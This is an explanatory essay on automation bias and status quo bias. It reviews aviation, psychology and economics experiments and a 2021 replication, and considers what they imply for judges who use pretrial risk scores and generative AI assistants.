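# Automation Bias and Status Quo Bias: The Experiments, and What They Imply for Judges Who Use AI

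## The two biases and how to recognize them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice or alerts at the expense of other available evidence, which leads to errors. Status quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often when it is the current or previous one than when it is presented on equal terms with the alternatives. Research on automation bias began in aviation and then moved into medicine. Research on status quo bias comes from economics and psychology, and much of it concerns everyday choices such as investments and health plans. Many American judges see a computed risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant, and judges in several countries have begun to use chatbots. Both biases affect when judges follow or disregard such advice, and they can have opposite effects.

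### Omission, commission and the default

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on flight simulations and related experiments, separates two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow automated advice that other available evidence contradicts. Suppose a defendant's file records a threat against a witness, but the risk score does not take threats into account. A judge who sees a low score and overlooks the threat makes an omission error. Now suppose the score is high only because it counts a conviction that, as the file plainly shows, belongs to someone else with the same name. A judge who relies on that score to detain the defendant makes a commission error.

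A missed problem counts as an omission error only if the person missed it because of the aid. People also miss things without computers, so blaming the aid requires evidence that the same person, or similar people, would have caught the problem unaided. Skitka ran a comparison group with no aid for this reason. The researchers worried that an aid meant to reduce human error would remove some errors and add new ones. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) ties a related problem, complacency, to heavy workload, when an operator has several tasks at once and the others draw attention away from the automated one.

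Researchers can detect status quo bias by presenting the same choice with and without a status quo. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) define the status quo as doing nothing or keeping one's current or previous decision. Their experiments compared how often people chose an option when it was the status quo with how often they chose it from a neutral list. Keeping an existing practice is weak evidence of bias by itself, because a court that has used the same bail schedule for twenty years may simply know that a change costs money and that nobody can say how well the replacement would work.

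A default is the option that takes effect if the decision-maker does nothing. It is often also the status quo, but a new form with a box already ticked can make an option the default even if nobody has ever chosen it.

### What reaches the judge

Algorithmic advice comes to judges as a score, as an explicit recommendation, or as text from a generative assistant.

Scores come from risk assessment instruments, which are formulas that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. One of the best known in the United States is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. It uses nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and past failures to appear, according to *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports courts that use the tool. The PSA assigns points for each factor and converts the totals into two scores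 from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for the risk of a violent offense.

A local court system writes a matrix that matches scores to conditions of release, because a score of 4 does not by itself include a recommendation. In the City of New Orleans, staff use the two scores to find a risk level from I to V, raise it by one if the violence flag is present, and look up the recommendation for that level. Level I is release without supervision, and Level III is release with standard supervision. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* calls the result a "presumptive release level" and says that a matrix should not include a recommendation to detain. A presumption gives the judge a starting point as well as information, and departing from it seems to call for a reason.

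Generative assistants such as ChatGPT produce prose rather than a number or, usually, a recommendation. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, accepts their use for summarizing long texts, with care, but advises against using them for legal research or legal analysis. Judges must check the output and always read the underlying documents. A summary that leaves out a party's best argument can easily lead to an omission error, and an invented precedent can lead to a commission error if the judge does not look it up. Reliance on prose is harder to measure, because a judge can keep half a paragraph and discard the rest. Fluent, assured language may also convey more confidence than the output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible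 but found no study that had tested it directly.

### Taking up a tool and following it

Adoption means starting to use a tool and continuing to use it. An override is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation in a given case. Different people may make the two decisions. In Utah the court system adopted the PSA for everyone, but the Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* says judges need not follow its recommendation, so a judge there can receive a score in every case and disregard them all. A judge elsewhere might use a chatbot only twice a year but copy its output both times. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the federal judges who answered a survey said they used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. That figure measures adoption but not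 how often the judges accepted what the tools produced.

Algorithm aversion is rejecting or discounting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. It can keep a tool out of a courtroom altogether or lead a judge to override the tool's advice. But not every override is aversion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that judges see things that the recorded data leave out. Some of these, perhaps an expression of remorse, may help predict what a defendant will do. Others, such as the defendant's demeanor or the judge's own fatigue, are mostly noise. A judge may also follow advice mainly when it matches what he or she already believes, including stereotypes. Researchers call this selective adherence, and a simple count of overrides will not reveal it.

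Status quo bias affects both decisions, and its direction can change between them. Before adoption it works against the tool. Polites and Karahanna (2012), in *Shackled to the Status Quo*, observe that a new system usually replaces all or part of an old one, so resistance often takes the form of a failure to switch. For a judge, the old system may be just a habit of reading the file and listening to the prosecutor. Sometimes the tool arrives without anyone having to seek it out. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notice of April 2025, judges in England and Wales received Microsoft's assistant Copilot Chat as part of a conventional update. That removes one obstacle to adoption, though a judge can still leave the program unopened.

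Once a court has adopted a tool, its output can itself become the default. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how this might work. A judge weighs two possible mistakes. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble does harm *a*, and releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime does harm *b*. A judge who wants to minimize expected harm releases the defendant whenever the probability of a bad outcome is at most *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *b* is three times *a*, the cutoff is 25 percent.

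McLaughlin and Spiess then add a penalty *d*, which the judge suffers only if a release goes wrong after the algorithm recommended detention. The penalty might represent an audit, public backlash, or the way a loss feels worse when compared with what the algorithm advised. When the algorithm recommends detention, the cutoff drops to *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*), which is one in five if *d* equals *a*. Suppose the judge has already counted the recommendation as evidence and puts a defendant's risk at 22 percent. The judge would release this defendant without the penalty but detain them with it. The recommendation therefore changes the cutoff as well as the judge's estimate of the risk.

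This model is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether real judges feel such a penalty. The term "default" is also a little loose here, because in most courts no recommendation takes effect until the judge signs an order. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a decision-maker may read a high score as implicit advice, so judges may feel the same pull even when the court shows them only scores.

### Why a high rate of agreement does not prove bias

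The rate at which a judge agrees with a tool is not enough to show whether the judge has automation bias. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases, each with two possible answers, release or detain, one of which is correct. The tool is right in 90 cases, and the judge's decisions match its recommendations in 92.

| | Judge alone: correct | Judge with tool: correct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right (90 cases) | 77 | 85 | +8 |
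| Tool wrong (10 cases) | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| All 100 cases | 84 | 88 | +4 |

With the tool, the judge agrees with it in 92 cases (85 where both are right and 7 where both are wrong). Without seeing its recommendations, the same judge would have matched them in 80 cases (77 where both were right and 3 where both were wrong). So most of the agreement comes from the judge and the tool reaching the same answer independently. A judge who never made a mistake would agree with the tool in 90 cases.

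The second row shows that where the tool was wrong, the judge made three errors alone and seven with the tool, so the tool caused a net four new errors. The figure is net because the tool could, for example, have caused five errors and prevented one. Overall accuracy still rose from 84 to 88, because the tool also corrected a net eight errors where it was right. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would miss the four new errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi insist on separating how well a tool predicts, how it compares with a judge, and what happens when the judge uses it. In this example, the tool alone scores 90 and the judge alone 84, but the judge using the tool scores only 88.

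Perhaps the judge still should not have relied on the tool less, because she would have been right in 90 cases if she had followed it every time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only over the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the tool's, because when the two match, nobody can tell whose answer the person followed. Here the judge's own answer differs from the tool's in 20 cases. The tool is right in 13 of them and the judge in 7.

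Assume, to keep things simple, that the judge never abandons an answer on which she and the tool already agreed. Then she switched to the tool's answer in 12 of the 20 cases, 8 times rightly and 4 times wrongly, and she held to her own in the other 8. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) has names for the four outcomes:

- correct AI reliance: 8 cases
- over-reliance: 4 cases
- correct self-reliance: 3 cases
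- incorrect self-reliance: 5 cases

She ended up right in 11 of the 20. Switching in 12 cases picked at random would have made her right in 10.6 on average, so she could barely tell when the tool was wrong. Guo and colleagues call the accuracy lost this way discrimination loss, and they separate it from the loss due to relying on a tool too much or too little overall. If nothing in the files could have helped her tell when the tool was wrong, the best policy was to side with it in all 20 disagreements, and by their definition she under-relied on it. If the files did contain the clues, a perfect reader would have been right in all 20, and in 97 of the 100 cases.

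The literature usually defines over-reliance more simply. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), defines it as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that standard the judge did both. Her four errors are still signs of automation bias, because in those cases she had read the evidence correctly on her own and then gave up the right answer. Whether it was unreasonable for her to defer is a separate question that depends on what she could have known about the tool.

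### What a study has to observe

The example also shows why a researcher needs the decisions made with the tool, the decisions made without it, and the correct answers. The decisions made with the tool show only that agreement was 92 percent, which fits a biased judge, a nearly flawless one, or one who happens to think like the algorithm. Adding the decisions made without the tool shows that it had an influence, because agreement rose from 80 to 92 percent. But without the correct answers, the eight corrections and the four new errors look the same, since all are moves toward the recommendation. A researcher who has the correct answers and the aided decisions, but no unaided ones, sees seven errors alongside seven pieces of wrong advice and could easily blame the tool for all of them, although the judge would have made three anyway.

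So to show automation bias, a study has to observe decisions without the advice, decisions with it, and the correct answer. Showing under-reliance requires the same evidence. The judge made five errors by going against correct advice, and only her unaided record shows that she had been making thirteen without it. Raees and Papangelis similarly criticize two common measures, the share of decisions that agree with the AI and the share that people change after seeing its advice, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

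Researchers have two main ways to get the unaided decisions. They can ask the same person to decide before and after seeing the advice, as in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. This allows the case-by-case sorting above, but the first answer becomes the person's own status quo, and people may cling to it more than they would in a court where the score is already on the file when they open it. Or researchers can choose at random which cases come with advice. This is closer to practice but yields only averages, the net four and the net eight. In addition, the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, so these studies are weak evidence about professionals.

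The correct answer is the hardest thing to establish in a real court. An experimenter can build it in, as Skitka did by telling participants that their gauges were always accurate, but judges have no such gauge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the selective labels problem, which is that researchers can observe whether a defendant offends on release only if a judge released that defendant. Even a known outcome may not settle whether a decision was right, since a sentencing judge also weighs punishment and deterrence. The legal correctness of an opinion is harder still to measure. Researchers can therefore often use field studies to show that a tool changed judges' decisions, but to show that it led judges into error, they need further assumptions about the people who stayed in jail.

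## Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 study of preference for the status quo

Unlike a study of automation bias, a study of status quo bias doesn't need a correct answer to check decisions against. For example, no color is correct for a station wagon, but if more people choose red when a red car is already waiting for them than when they pick from four cars on equal terms, the red car's position has influenced the choice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser used comparisons like this in their experiments. The results can show that people favor the status quo, but not that anyone who kept it chose badly.

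### The questionnaire

The participants were 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, most of them first-year MBA students. They spent 20 to 25 minutes in class filling in a questionnaire, without pay. Six of the questions described a decision and offered a short list of options. The students had to divide a highway safety budget, invest an inheritance, bid for an army mattress contract, choose a teaching job, expand a state's prisons and pick the color of a car.

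Each of these six questions came in fifteen versions. In a neutral version all the options were new, while in a status quo version one option was already in place and the student could keep it or change to another. The researchers asked each question with four options, which took five versions, one neutral and one for each option as the status quo. They also asked it with three options, which took four versions, and with two pairs of options, which took three versions each. Each student saw only one version of any question, so the study compares groups of students and cannot show that any one student was biased.

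The versions of the inheritance question differed only slightly. In the neutral version, the student has inherited a large sum of money from a great-uncle and is considering four investments. Shares in a moderate-risk company have a 50 percent chance of rising 30 percent within a year, a 20 percent chance of staying level and a 30 percent chance of falling 20 percent. Shares in a high-risk company have a 40 percent chance of doubling, a 30 percent chance of staying level and a 30 percent chance of falling 40 percent. Treasury securities return a nearly certain 9 percent, and municipal bonds return 6 percent free of tax. In a status quo version, the student instead inherits a portfolio, with a significant part already invested in one of the four options, for instance the moderate-risk company. The student is also told that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant.

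In the car question, the student is on a waiting list for a Volvo station wagon and has agreed to accept any color it comes in to speed up delivery. In the neutral version, the dealer calls to say that four suitable cars have arrived, and the student picks one. In a status quo version, the dealer called two days ago about a single car, say, a red one. When the student comes to collect it, three more have arrived that morning in other colors, and the student may take any of the four.

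This is how often students chose each option in the four-option versions of the two questions:

| Option | As the status quo | Neutral version | As an alternative to the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver car | 76% | 52% | 50% |
| Red car | 53% | 22% | 15% |
| White car | 28% | 17% | 9% |
| Tan car | 13% | 9% | 2% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
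| Treasury securities | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |

Red more than doubled its share when it was the car already on offer. The groups were small, though. Only 23 students answered the neutral car question, so the 22 percent who chose red were five people. The inheritance question gave a weaker result. Each of the four investments was chosen most often when it was the status quo, but the difference between the first and last columns was statistically significant only for municipal bonds.

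The car result also depended on the number of cars offered. When students chose among three colors, 50 percent chose silver when it was the status quo and 54 percent when it was an alternative. When the choice was between tan and white, students chose each color less often as the status quo than as the alternative. The 1988 data therefore already gave some reason to doubt that the effect on car color was robust.

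The pattern is clearer across all six questions. In 46 of 66 cases, people chose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often in the neutral version, and least often when it was an alternative. If position had no influence, roughly one option in six would fall in that order by chance. The researchers also tested the difference between the status quo and alternative rates 54 times, and 31 of the differences were significant at the lenient 10 percent level, compared with about five expected by chance.

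The researchers tested two other possible explanations for the effect. The status quo option always came first on the list, and people may favor whatever comes first, so the researchers shuffled the options in the neutral versions and found no effect of order. Seminar audiences also suspected that students were imagining some cost of switching, so the researchers reworded several questions to make such costs less plausible. The answers did not change significantly.

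### The fitted equations

To summarize the size of the bias, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two straight lines to the pooled results from all six questions:

SQ = 0.177 + 0.83 × NEUT

ASQ = 0.83 × NEUT

NEUT is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version. SQ is the share who choose it when it is the status quo, and ASQ is the share who choose it when another option is the status quo. The second line also had a constant, but it was so close to zero that the researchers dropped it.

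The two lines have the same slope because the shares in each version must add up to 100 percent. In a choice between two options, as the status quo option's neutral share rises, the other option must lose share at the same rate as the status quo option gains it. The same rule means that the constant and the slope in the first equation should add up to about 1, and they do.

The equations describe a group in which about 17 percent of people keep the status quo whatever it is, while the other 83 percent choose as they would from a neutral list. The same totals would appear if everyone leaned slightly toward the status quo. Since no student saw two versions of a question, the data cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

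Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrate the equations with an election, which they offer as a metaphor, not an account of real elections. Suppose two candidates would split the vote evenly if neither held the office. If one is the incumbent, that candidate's share becomes 0.177 + 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.592, a win of 59 to 41. Even an incumbent who would get only 39 percent in a neutral contest would narrowly win. With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent gets 0.177 + 0.83 × 0.25, or 38.5 percent, and each challenger gets 20.5 percent.

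Working the first equation through for options of different popularity shows which ones gain most:

| Share in the neutral version | Share as the status quo | Gain in percentage points | Gain relative to the neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 16 | 160% |
| 25% | 38.5% | 13.5 | 54% |
| 50% | 59% | 9 | 18% |
| 80% | 84% | 4 | 5% |

Making an option the status quo can win over only people who would otherwise have chosen something else, and there are many more of them when the option is unpopular. The students' answers are not evidence that judges behave the same way, but if they did, making a release level the presumptive one would change the most decisions where few judges would otherwise have chosen it.

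The equations were the same, within the margin of error, for two, three and four options. So when Samuelson and Zeckhauser write that the bias grows with the number of options, they mean that the relative gain in the last column grows. Adding options usually reduces each one's neutral share, and options with small shares gain proportionally more.

The equations give only rough predictions for any particular decision. The red car had a neutral share of 22 percent, and the first equation predicts that 36 percent would choose it as the status quo, but 53 percent did. For the moderate-risk shares, it predicts 44 percent, and the actual figure was 39. The researchers pooled the questions about budgets, jobs, prisons and cars into one regression without allowing for differences between them, and they advise caution in interpreting its significance tests.

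### Water, offices and aircraft

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also tested for the bias in three tasks that were less like choosing from a short list. In the first, the student plays a newly appointed water commissioner who has 450,000 acre-feet to divide between a town and nearby farms during a drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The town wants 260,000 and the farmers want more than 350,000. Depending on the version of the question, the student reads that the previous commissioner gave the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in the last drought, three years earlier.

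Students who read the lowest figure gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average. Those who read the middle figure gave 183,000, and those who read the highest gave 200,000. Raising the old allocation by 200,000 raised the average new one by 47,000, a little under a quarter as much. Some of the old figure's influence may have been sensible, since a new commissioner could suppose that the previous one had reasons for it.

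The second task measured the bias in money. The student imagines running a small consulting firm whose lease is about to end. In one version, the firm is in an older building, and the student states how much extra rent it would be worth paying to move to a newer, more convenient one. In the other, the firm is already in the newer building, and the student states how large a rent cut it would take to move to the older one. In most copies of the question, the new landlord pays the moving costs.

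Someone without a bias would value the better office the same whether gaining it or giving it up. A rent increase and a rent cut start from different rents, so the researchers converted both to a percentage of the rent in the newer building. On that basis, students in the older building would pay 10.1 percent for the better office, while students in the newer one wanted 22.4 percent to give it up. Samuelson and Zeckhauser take the midpoint, about 16.25 percent, as the true value of the difference between the offices. Each group's answer differs from it by about 6 percentage points, in the direction that favors staying. They conclude that the bias acts like a moving cost equal to 38 percent of what the better office is worth.

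In the third task, the students created their own status quo, which the researchers had assigned in the earlier tasks. The students leased aircraft for a regional airline for one year and then for the next, and they could change the fleet between years at no charge. Before each decision they read a forecast of good conditions (strong demand and stable fares) or bad ones (weaker demand and price wars). Some students read the good forecast first, and others read the bad one first.

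The test compares people who face the same forecast with and without a previous choice behind them. Most students lease a large fleet when they expect a good year. If they then cling to it, more of them should have a large fleet in a bad second year than among students for whom the bad year comes first. In the same way, students who start with a bad year should have fewer large fleets in the good year that follows. The researchers ran four versions with different sets of fleets to choose from. These are the shares of students who chose a large fleet:

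| Version | Good forecast, first year | Good forecast, after a bad year | Bad forecast, first year | Bad forecast, after a good year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| 2 | 74% | 37% | 34% | 49% |
| 3 | 58% | 69% | 66% | 58% |
| 4 | 87% | 66% | 62% | 79% |

In version 1, about four students in five kept the fleet they already had, but some of them may have thought the same fleet best in good years and bad, so this figure is not strong evidence of bias on its own. The proper comparisons went in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant. In version 3, both went in the opposite direction, again without reaching significance. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this to an option that combined a large fleet with extra advertising, which students chose more often in bad times than in good ones.

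Version 2 gave a large and significant difference under the good forecast. The article also calls the difference under the bad forecast significant, but its p-value is 0.15, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only version 4 showed clear effects in both directions. The researchers designed it after seeing the mixed results of the earlier versions, to get the cleanest evidence they could, so its success is less convincing than it would have been in a first attempt. Another possible explanation is that, after a bad year, students reasonably put less trust in a forecast of good times. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling students that the first forecast had been accurate so far.

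The airline results are the weakest in the study. People seem to have stuck less consistently to their own earlier choice than to a status quo somebody else set. This slightly eases the worry that people in before-and-after experiments on AI advice cling to their first answer.

### Health plans and retirement savings

Students answering a questionnaire have nothing at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at two real decisions that people can revisit every year. The first was the choice of health insurance at Harvard, where 9,185 employees belonged to one of eight plans in 1986. A traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan covered 62 percent of enrolled employees in 1980 and 30 percent in 1986, as health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which generally limit members to their own doctors, took over much of the market.

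Most of this fall came from new employees, who chose differently from the people already there. Very few enrollees changed plans. In two of the three years the researchers examined, fewer than 4 percent did.

New employees have no Harvard plan to keep, so their choices also provide a baseline, like the answers to the neutral version of the questionnaire. If long-standing employees with similar needs belong to the old plan much more often, the reason may be that they started there. The comparison works only because tastes had changed. If new employees in 1986 had wanted the same plans as new employees in the 1970s, the two groups would have looked alike even if nobody had ever reconsidered their choice.

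Older people preferred the traditional plan and new employees tended to be younger, so the researchers compared people within age groups:

| Age | New enrollees (1985–86) in the traditional plan | Long-standing enrollees in the traditional plan |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

The long-standing enrollees had joined a plan before 1980, or by 1982 in the youngest group, where very few had joined earlier. In each age group, they were about two to four times as likely as new enrollees to be in the traditional plan. Transfers were far too rare to close the gap. Employees would have had to leave the traditional plan at about twelve times the 1986–87 rate for it to be as uncommon among existing members as among that year's new members.

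The comparison controls for age but not for other differences between the groups. Employees who have been at a university for seven years or more may have different incomes, families or medical histories from new arrivals. They are also more likely to have a doctor they know, and moving to an HMO could mean giving that doctor up. An employee who has just moved to the area has no local doctor to lose. Long-standing employees may therefore have kept their plan because they preferred the status quo or because they wanted to keep their doctor, and the enrollment figures would look the same either way.

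Data from 1985 fit this second reading. That year Harvard introduced a cheaper version of the traditional plan, with higher deductibles but the same free choice of doctor. About 5 percent of all enrollees, 466 people, moved to it from the standard version. That was more than the number who changed plans for any reason in either of the next two years. So some employees did switch when they could keep their doctors. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also suggest that they switched because a familiar plan with one change is easier to evaluate than several unfamiliar HMOs.

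The second field study covered the retirement plans of TIAA-CREF, which served about 850,000 people in 1986, including faculty across the United States. Members divided their contributions between TIAA, a fund of bonds, mortgages and real estate, and CREF, a stock fund. They could change the division for future contributions every year at no cost, and nearly all of them knew it. Yet in a 1986 survey only 28 percent had ever changed it, after an average of 12 years in the plan. Only one in three called their original division an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess.

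These figures show great persistence but are poor evidence of bias. Among members in their thirties, 49 percent of new members and 48 percent of existing ones divided their money equally between the funds, and most of the other differences were also small. Because new members wanted roughly what earlier members had wanted, the comparison could not show whether existing members would have kept their allocations even if their preferences had changed. The largest gaps were among older members. Of those aged 60 and over, 38 percent of new members put everything into TIAA, the safer fund, compared with 33 percent of existing ones. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conjecture that the existing members had kept a strategy they chose when retirement was far off.

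### The 2021 replication

The 1988 article became a standard reference, but for three decades nobody seems to have published a preregistered replication, meaning one whose hypotheses and analysis were recorded before data collection. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) reports one, with American participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A first group of 311 people answered the highway budget and car color questions. A year later, a second group of 316 answered those two and the inheritance and teaching job questions.

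The researchers used only the four-option versions. They made participants answer comprehension questions before seeing the options, including one about the current arrangement, and they randomized the order of the options instead of always listing the status quo first. They also calculated that the original experiments had, on average, only a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size they reported. Such calculations are uncertain, but low power would help explain why so many of the individual results in 1988 were not statistically significant.

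The replication measures effects with Cohen's *h*, which defines the difference between two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, as 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In the 1988 study, students chose the red car 53 percent of the time when it was the status quo and 15 percent of the time when it was an alternative, which gives an *h* of 0.84.

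Three of the four questions replicated. The highway budget gave the most consistent result. In both groups, significantly more people chose each way of dividing the money when it was the status quo than when it was an alternative, and the smallest effect was 0.44. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 for the teaching jobs and from 0.16 to 0.47 for the inheritance. In the inheritance question, the difference was not significant for two of the four investments, the moderate-risk and high-risk shares. Xiao and colleagues still count that question as replicated, because all four investments followed the expected order and the effects were about as large as in 1988.

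Samuelson and Zeckhauser also compared the status quo version with the neutral one. This comparison is stricter, since an option presented as an alternative has a low share partly because another option has the status quo advantage. The effects were smaller here, from 0.23 to 0.58 for the jobs and from 0.09 to 0.31 for the investments.

The car question did not replicate. In the first group, participants chose no color significantly more often when it was the status quo than when it was an alternative. In the second, they did so for red, with an effect of 0.46, and for tan, by a narrower margin, but they chose silver slightly less often when it was the status quo. The smallest effect for any color in 1988 was 0.45, about the same as the largest in 2021.

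Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons, none of which their data could test. People may have firmer preferences about colors than about safety budgets. The first car was also just the one the dealer happened to have, so nobody had really chosen it. Another suggestion affects how to interpret the whole study. Changing a car's color before collecting it is free and carries no uncertainty, whereas a professor who changes colleges has to move house and may dislike the new colleagues, even if the question doesn't mention it. If the bias is weakest where switching clearly has no drawbacks, some of what the other questions measured may have been a reasonable response to drawbacks that participants imagined. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, a later laboratory study using gambles, proposes another possible factor, which is how dissimilar the options are.

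The replication did not test much of the 1988 study. It left out the water, office and airline tasks, did not vary the number of options, and never gave participants an earlier choice of their own to stick to. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the bias exists but advise caution about the original claim that it is pervasive.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested three of the questions in conversations with a chatbot, which is closer to how a judge might encounter a set of options today. They recruited 1,256 people online, kept 1,100 in the final sample, and gave each person one question with two options. After an undemanding conversation, 51 percent of participants chose to give 60 percent of the highway budget to car safety when that was the current division, compared with 14 percent when it was the alternative.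 For one of the teaching jobs, the figures were 70 and 53 percent. The inheritance question showed no significant effect.

Pilli and Nallur also expected people to lean more on the status quo when they were mentally tired, so some participants first had to do arithmetic and remember details during the conversation. These participants reported much more mental effort, but their bias was not significantly stronger. The chatbot followed a script and did not recommend either option, so the experiment shows only that the wording of a question can have its usual effect when a chatbot asks it.

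## Why people keep the status quo, and whether judges do

The 1988 questionnaire showed that people keep the status quo more often than they would choose the same option from a neutral list, but it did not show why. How to reduce the bias depends on the reason. If judges stay with a presumptive release level because departing from it means filling in another form, a court can drop the form, but that will change little if they stay because they fear blame for a release that goes wrong.

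### Rational choice, misperception and commitment

Samuelson and Zeckhauser sort the possible explanations into rational choice, cognitive misperception and psychological commitment. A rational person may keep the status quo because switching takes money or effort, or because finding and comparing alternatives does. A shopper who has tried neither of two equally appealing brands might pick one at random, but if it proves reliable, the shopper has good reason to keep buying it and never try the other. Even people who have forgotten why they made a choice can sensibly assume they had a reason instead of working it out again.

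If this were the whole explanation, the bias would disappear once switching was free and people knew as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought their questions met both conditions, but they still found the bias. They conceded that a student might keep the existing highway budget or the old prison, assuming that somebody had chosen it for a good reason. This concession looks more important after the 2021 replication, which found that the bias was most consistent for the highway budget and weakest for the car, as the rational explanation predicts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people may trust a public budget because many others have already scrutinized it.

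The best known of the misperceptions is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Suppose losses count double, and a professor is choosing between a college that pays $3,000 more a year and one whose location is worth $2,000 a year to her. If she already works at the better-located college, she would gain $3,000 by moving, but the loss would feel like $4,000, so she stays. If she already works at the better-paying one, she would gain $2,000 by moving, but the loss would feel like $6,000, so she stays there too. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) explain status quo bias this way in *The endowment effect, loss aversion, and status quo bias*. Their example is an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and would neither sell a bottle nor buy another at the later price of $200.

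Loss aversion should matter only where a change means giving something up. Samuelson and Zeckhauser doubted that it fully explained status quo bias, because they found the bias in questions about budgets and cars that did not mention gains or losses. This is weak support for their doubt, since a student can see a cut to a safety program as a loss without prompting.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser preferred to explain the bias by anchoring, in which people start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. Anchoring predicts that new answers will follow old ones even when the old ones carry no information. Answers to the drought question fit this prediction, unless students treated the old allocation as evidence of what the new one should be. Anchoring is also hard to apply to choices between separate options, such as car colors, because there is no figure to adjust. For these choices, Samuelson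 and Zeckhauser describe a variant of anchoring in which an employee who understands her own health plan compares it with one or two others and ignores the rest.

Psychological commitment covers several motives. People who have sunk money or effort into something often carry on to avoid wasting it, so the bias should grow with the investment. People also expect to regret a bad result more if they caused it by changing something. Regret should matter mainly where they will find out how the rejected option would have turned out. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought this was true of the questions about the inheritance, the contract bid and the teaching job. But they also found the bias in other questions, so regret cannot explain all of it.

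People also want consistency and control, which should tie them more firmly to a status quo they picked than to one somebody assigned. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, 27 people each held a football card in a lottery for $50, so a card was worth about $1.85. People who had received a card at random wanted $1.96 on average to give it up, while those who had picked their own wanted $8.67. The weak results of the 1988 airline task, where students had made the earlier choice themselves, point the other way.

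### Keeping things as they are, or doing nothing

In everyday life, people who keep the status quo usually also do nothing, so either preference could produce the same behavior. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated the two. (Omission here means not acting. It is different from an omission error with an automated aid.)

They told 20 people about four investors, each of whom would have been $1,200 better off with a different stock. Paul thought about switching and decided against it. George switched. Frank's investment manager proposed a switch, and Frank did not object. Henry's manager proposed one too, but Henry objected and kept his shares. Participants ranked the four by how bad they would feel, from 1 for the worst to 4 for the least bad. These are the average ranks:

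| | Did nothing | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same shares | Paul, 3.35 | Henry, 1.40 |
| Ended up with different shares | Frank, 2.20 | George, 2.05 |

If change itself caused the regret, Frank should feel worse than Henry. Participants thought Henry would feel worse, and their answers followed the same pattern in four other stories, including ones about a canceled job and a missed flight.

In a second experiment, fifty people chose between pairs of options, such as insurance policies with different deductibles, in nine versions. In some versions the current policy would continue unless they acted, and in others it would change unless they objected. Among pairs of answers that differed depending on which option required action, 72 percent favored doing nothing. Among those that differed depending on which option was the status quo, only 51 percent favored the status quo, about what chance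 would produce.

In one exception, when both options required an action, 62 percent of the conflicting pairs favored the status quo. This exception most resembles a courtroom, because a judge usually has to sign an order whichever way the case goes. Ritov and Baron recommend forcing a decision either way as a remedy for the bias, but judging by their own data, this would probably weaken the bias without removing it. In a follow-up, *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov again found an overall bias toward omission. People always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that led to it. For the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed.

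### Loss aversion or inertia

Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that people keep the status quo because they need a motive to change anything, and their preferences are often too vague to supply one. Someone might have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to $7. She will not sell a mug she owns for less than $7, or pay more than $3 for one she doesn't own. Economists usually attribute such gaps to loss aversion, but Gal argues that it isn't needed to explain the bias.

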